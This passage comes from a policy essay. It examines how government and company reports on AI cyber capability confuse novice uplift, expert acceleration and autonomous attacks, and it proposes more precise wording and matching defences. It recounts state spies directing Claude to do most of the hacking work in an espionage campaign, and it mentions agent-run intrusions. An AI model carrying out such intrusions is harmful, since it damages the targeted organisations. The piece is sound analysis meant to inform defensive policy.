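Cost per success is therefore the better guide to harm from attacks that people already know how to carry out, especially against poorly defended victims. It is a worse guide when one very hard step keeps nearly everyone out, because nobody can measure it until an attack succeeds. The first success deserves attention even if it was expensive, since the next ones may cost much less.

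Testers can capture both peak skill and cost by reporting the cost per success for each kind of target. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. Someone tracking only peak skill would see the first improvement but not the second. A state team that wanted to get into one such network would hardly notice the $261 difference, but a criminal group that wanted to get into 1,000 would save $261,000.

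## How reports to officials have mixed the claims

Officials often learn about an AI cyber test from one or two sentences in a summary. In several widely read documents from 2025 and 2026, those sentences suggest that AI lets unskilled people carry out cyberattacks, although the evidence came from models working alone or from skilled attackers. Most of the errors are small, and the right information is often elsewhere in the same document, but the errors matter because each of the three claims calls for a different response.

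### AISI's difficulty labels

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines the difficulty levels of its cyber tasks by how much skill and experience a person would need to complete them. An apprentice-level task needs less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task usually needs more than ten. The models worked on the tasks alone, so the levels don't show who could carry out an attack with a model's help.

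The finding that models complete half of apprentice-level tasks supports the claim that they can do many short, separate tasks without help. Labels like "apprentice-level" are easy to misread as supporting a much broader claim, that AI can turn a beginner into an apprentice. An apprentice can already do such tasks and might gain little from the model. A complete beginner might gain more, but would have to know which task to give it and what to do with the answer.

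The expert label also makes a result about peak skill sound like general expertise. A more careful version of the finding would be:

> In 2025 a model working alone completed at least one cyber task that usually requires more than ten years' experience. We did not measure how much the model would help a beginner or an expert.

AISI makes a bigger jump at the end of its chapter on agents. The evidence there is about automation. By mid-2025 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person at least an hour more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI then warns that the same capabilities "may also lower barriers for malicious actors". Many readers would take this to mean that less skilled people could attack. But an agent that finishes more work by itself might mainly save time for people who could have done the work anyway. AISI did say "may", and the inference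 is plausible, but its tests of agents don't provide evidence for it. It could have written:

> AI agents can now finish longer software tasks without help, so attackers may be able to delegate more of their work to them. We don't yet know whether this lets less skilled people carry out attacks.

In biology, AISI had better grounds for talking about barriers, because it had compared non-experts with and without AI. Its shorter account, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, combines the subjects and concludes that the results in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity show that AI could make high-stakes activities "faster and more accessible". "Faster" suggests expert acceleration and "more accessible" suggests novice uplift. The cyber tests measured neither, but the biology results give some support to both, since models wrote in seconds the kind of laboratory protocol that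 takes an expert hours, and non-experts wrote better protocols with AI than without it.

### The government's press release

The British government announced AISI's findings on 18 December 2025 in a press release titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The government wrote that the expert-level task requires "up to 10 years" of experience, but AISI had written "over 10 years" and "10+ years". This turned a minimum into a maximum, so even a task requiring six months' experience would fit the government's description. The change was probably a mistake, and it makes the result sound less impressive than it was.

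More seriously, the press release omits that models still mostly failed at two stages of AISI's simulated attack. AISI's executive summary and list of five key findings omit this too. AISI also scored each stage in isolation, so success at one stage didn't show that a model could reach it from the stage before.

The government did give a general warning that these were controlled tests, not real-world use. Readers could infer from this that a model might do worse outside the laboratory, but not that models were already failing inside it. According to the release, the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete without human direction was also doubling about every eight months. A reader could reasonably have concluded that AI was close to running whole attacks by itself. The caveat that models were failing in the tests was accurate and important at the time, though it would need updating now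 because models have since completed entire simulated attacks.

The order of the findings could mislead readers too. Two bullet points after the cyber result, the government says that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. AISI had experiments with people to support that claim, but only in biology. Someone skimming the list could assume that it had found the same thing about hacking. The cyber finding could have read:

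In 2025 a model working alone completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. Such tasks usually require more than ten years' experience. But models still mostly failed at two of the three reported stages of a simulated attack.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is meant to give governments a shared view of the evidence. It distinguishes between AI that assists with an attack and AI that executes one. This separates autonomous operation from the other two claims, but it groups novice uplift with expert acceleration, because "assist" covers both a beginner who needs instructions and a professional who wants to save time.

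Bengio and colleagues base their claim about beginners on underground marketplaces, which they write sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware that "lower the skill threshold" for attacks. Sales don't show whether the buyers succeed, or what they could have done with older kits. Suppose 1,000 beginners buy an AI tool and 60 of them complete an attack. If 50 of the 1,000 would have succeeded with an older kit, the uplift is one percentage point, even though all 60 attackers used AI.

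Elsewhere in the chapter, Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They say it is unclear whether AI enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication. In their assessment of data and password theft, they judge that AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary, but that some attackers would have been unlikely to attack without it. That is a claim of novice uplift, or something close to it, but it rests mainly on incident reports. The sentence about marketplaces would fit this evidence better if it read:

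> Criminals can now buy ready-made AI tools for cyberattacks. Nobody has established how often the buyers succeed, or how many could have done the same with older tools.

The chapter is less consistent about the scale of attacks. According to its key points, AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks is uncertain because causes are hard to establish. A later passage says that AI is contributing to observed increases in speed and scale, though its exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown. An official could quote either passage, but the first fits the evidence better, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

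One of the key points may also combine two different contests. It describes an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and so placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The main text links the 77% to a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which the competitors used AI systems. TechInformed gives a corrected total for that contest of 54 out of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, for all the systems together. Whichever figure is right, it measures how well AI finds flaws, but a ranking against human teams could easily lead officials to think that AI is better than most people at carrying out attacks.

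The statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack has simply aged. Bengio and colleagues based it on evidence from before December 2025 and published it five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It is still useful if it carries its date:

> In evidence published before December 2025, nobody had reported a real cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help.

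Summaries of the report gave the marketplace claim more prominence than the report itself did. In the full report, the claim is one sentence in the body of the chapter and isn't among the key points. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, includes it in the main finding on cyberattacks, which doesn't mention the uncertainty about scale. A policy analysis, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, puts the claim directly after AISI's finding that success on apprentice-level tasks had risen to 50%. The pairing makes it look as though AISI had measured a fall in the skill attackers need.

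Other readers kept more of the original distinctions. The law firm Hogan Lovells told its clients about the marketplaces, but added that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. TechInformed explained the difference between assisting an attack and executing one. It also quoted Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, who said that attackers were using AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, enabling more attacks with less technical expertise. He may be right, but finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits is skilled work, so his examples support expert acceleration at least as well as novice uplift.

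### Anthropic's report and its testimony to Congress

Professional spies ran the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes them as a well-resourced group that had built its own software for directing many copies of Claude. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

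This is good evidence that AI can save skilled attackers a lot of work. The hours don't measure the saving, because an expert working by hand might have needed more or less time than Claude did.

In its conclusions, however, Anthropic wrote that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now "potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". No such group took part in the campaign. Anthropic's reasoning seems to be that the spies mostly used free, standard hacking tools that anyone can get. But the spies also had the skill to connect those tools to Claude and to spot its false results, which a less experienced group might lack.

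Anthropic's prediction may still have been right. In 2026 an apparently unskilled attacker used agents to break into at least 14 companies. But that evidence didn't exist in November 2025, and Anthropic could have summarised what it did have like this:

A well-resourced state group used Claude to do most of the technical work in attacks on about 30 organisations, while people approved the main steps. Less experienced groups may be able to do the same in future, but this case doesn't show that they can now.

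Anthropic's wording on autonomy was more careful, but easy to shorten into something inaccurate. In the web version of the report, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The word "substantial" is necessary because Anthropic also estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

Anthropic described the case better when it testified to Congress a month later, because it made clear who had gained and what the comparison was. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) includes a statement by Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Graham wrote that the attack showed current models could uplift "dedicated, sophisticated groups". A footnote defined uplift as how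 much people benefit from a model compared with attempting the same thing without one.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that one operator used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team. If the team would also have needed the operator to manage it, and its work would have been no better, that would be an elevenfold expert acceleration. He added that the attack still needed people to check results and make decisions. He forecast that a wider range of attackers would try to misuse models as they improved.

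The House Committee on Homeland Security had already accurately described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of its request for testimony, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). At the hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar made the broader claim that advanced technologies such as AI and quantum computing were also helping poorly resourced countries and organised criminals.

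Other people's accounts of the attack lost some of this precision. The subtitle of Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* calls it the "first autonomous" attack of its kind by a nation state, but the opening paragraph says "largely autonomous". Lee also describes about 30 US targets, while Graham's statement describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

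### Danger thresholds joined by "or"

Companies' danger thresholds can mix the claims by joining them with "or". According to the Frontier Model Forum's table of its members' thresholds, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets "or" by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The first ability is autonomous operation, but the second may only save time for an expert who does everything else. Anthropic's threshold covers models that "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, so a model can meet it by either helping an attacker or replacing one. Meta separates the abilities, with one level for automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network and another for finding and exploiting unknown flaws.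 Using "or" makes sense in a rule for when to add safeguards, since either ability could justify them. But when a company announces that a model has reached the level, it should specify which ability it found. It could say: "The model reached High because it can find and exploit vulnerabilities without help. We have not shown that it can carry out a whole attack."

### How the NCSC rates uplift

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, is short but still separates types of attacker. It rates how much AI would help three groups at five stages of an attack over the following two years.

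| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
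| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale runs from minimal to moderate, then plain "uplift", then significant. Many readers would not guess that plain "uplift" means more than "moderate uplift". For predictions in the text, the NCSC uses phrases such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility", each with a published probability range.

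An official can learn much more from this table than from a statement that AI lowers barriers. The NCSC expected the least-skilled attackers to gain most from AI in phishing and nothing in moving through a network. If that is right, a beginner attacking the accountancy firm could write a more convincing fake invoice but would be no better at finding the backups.

The assessment has its own weaknesses. The NCSC based it on intelligence and expert judgement, not on experiments with attackers. It also uses "uplift" both for gaining an ability and for working more efficiently, so the table separates kinds of attacker but not kinds of help. The table gives less-skilled attackers a moderate uplift in malware and exploits, which is hard to reconcile with the text's statement that any limited uplift in this area would probably go only to attackers who were already capable. The NCSC may have meant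 that less-skilled attackers would get tools that more capable groups had made with AI, as it predicts elsewhere.

The NCSC's press release, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, says that AI helps relatively unskilled attackers gain access and gather information. An official who read only that sentence would still know which attackers and which parts of an attack the NCSC meant.

In its next assessment, which looks ahead to 2027, the NCSC also said who would benefit and how. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* reports that the NCSC predicted novices would get help from services that other criminals build with AI. The NCSC expected skilled attackers to use AI to develop exploits for unknown flaws, and thought a fully automated advanced attack was unlikely before 2027. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide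 in UK*, it expected only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own models for attacks, and everyone else to use existing ones.

People can check predictions like these separately. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably shows that the NCSC was too confident about full automation, depending on what counts as an advanced attack, but the NCSC could still be right about novices. A prediction that AI will "make attacks easier" would be much harder to test.

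### Matching measures to claims

The three claims matter to officials because different measures work best against each threat.

| Threat | Measures that fit it best | How they help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who gain new abilities | Safeguards on public models | Refusals and bans stop people who can't do the refused step themselves | Attackers can switch to an open-weight model |
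| Experts who work faster | Faster patching, and vetted access to the most capable models | Patching leaves less time to use an exploit, and vetting keeps the best models from some attackers | Some systems are hard to update, and attackers can steal accounts |
| AI that attacks without people | Automatic detection and response | Software can cut off an intruder before a person has read the alarm | False alarms interrupt legitimate work |

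Patching shows why it helps to know who the attacker is. Intertek's *NCSC assesses impact of AI on cyber threats to 2027* reports that the NCSC expects AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use by attackers. Suppose a skilled group needs 10 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit, and a company takes 14 days to install the update. The company is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the group's work to two days, the company is exposed for 12. Having chatbots refuse to help beginners wouldn't reduce that exposure, but installing updates within five days would cut it to three.

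Detection matters more when the attacker is an AI agent that can work at any hour. Suppose an agent breaks into the accountancy firm at midnight and needs five hours to find and copy the client files. Someone who reads the alarm at eight in the morning is three hours too late. The firm would need software that could disconnect the machine during the night, or a service that watches its network around the clock.

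Bengio and colleagues warn that broad refusals can hamper defenders, who often need to ask a model the same questions as attackers. Defenders already find AI security tools harder to adopt because there are no standard ways to check that the tools are reliable, an assurance attackers don't need. An official who mistook evidence about state spies for evidence about beginners might therefore tighten safeguards in a way that makes defence harder without doing much to stop the spies.

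The measures overlap. Installing updates protects against both beginners and experts, and automatic detection works whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Confusing the claims would matter less if a government could afford every measure, but it does the most harm when officials have to decide which measures to take first.

### Whether looser wording is defensible

Distinguishing the claims takes few words, which matters because a minister may read only one page on AI, and cyberattacks may get two lines of it. The government's sentence about the expert-level task has 21 words, and the corrected version above has 36, including the missing caveat about multi-stage attacks. The committee in Congress described the espionage campaign in three words. If space is tight, a writer should keep the subject of the test ("a model working alone" or "a state group using AI") and cut the background.

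A better defence of mixing the claims is that agents are making them overlap. The title of RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reflects this view, and the study's result supports it for undefended targets. But going from agents to novices is still an inference, and a briefing can say so: "An agent solved these tasks with simple instructions, so we think novices could use it to attack poorly defended systems." Officials can then tell the result from the inference, and revise the inference if a trial with novices contradicts it.

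Even if agents made novices as capable as experts at hacking, officials would still need to know who was attacking. A novice who relies on a company's agent loses it when the company closes the account, but a state team can run its own model and wait for months.

Waiting for firm evidence can leave people unprotected, as Bengio and colleagues recognise, but assuming the worst isn't always safer, because it can draw money away from a more useful measure. Suppose novices cause $10 million of harm a year and experts cause $100 million. Safeguards would prevent 80% of the novices' harm and 5% of the experts', saving $13 million, while faster patching would prevent 30% of both, saving $33 million. If a briefing led officials to swap the two groups' totals, safeguards would appear to save $80.5 million. Officials who could afford only one measure would then choose safeguards and lose $20 million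 in savings.

Officials can be cautious without overstating the evidence. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it had found no definitive evidence of a dangerous level of ability, but it tightened its protections because further testing might find some. A cyber briefing could likewise state that nobody has yet shown that AI lets beginners carry out serious attacks, and still recommend stronger safeguards in case it does.
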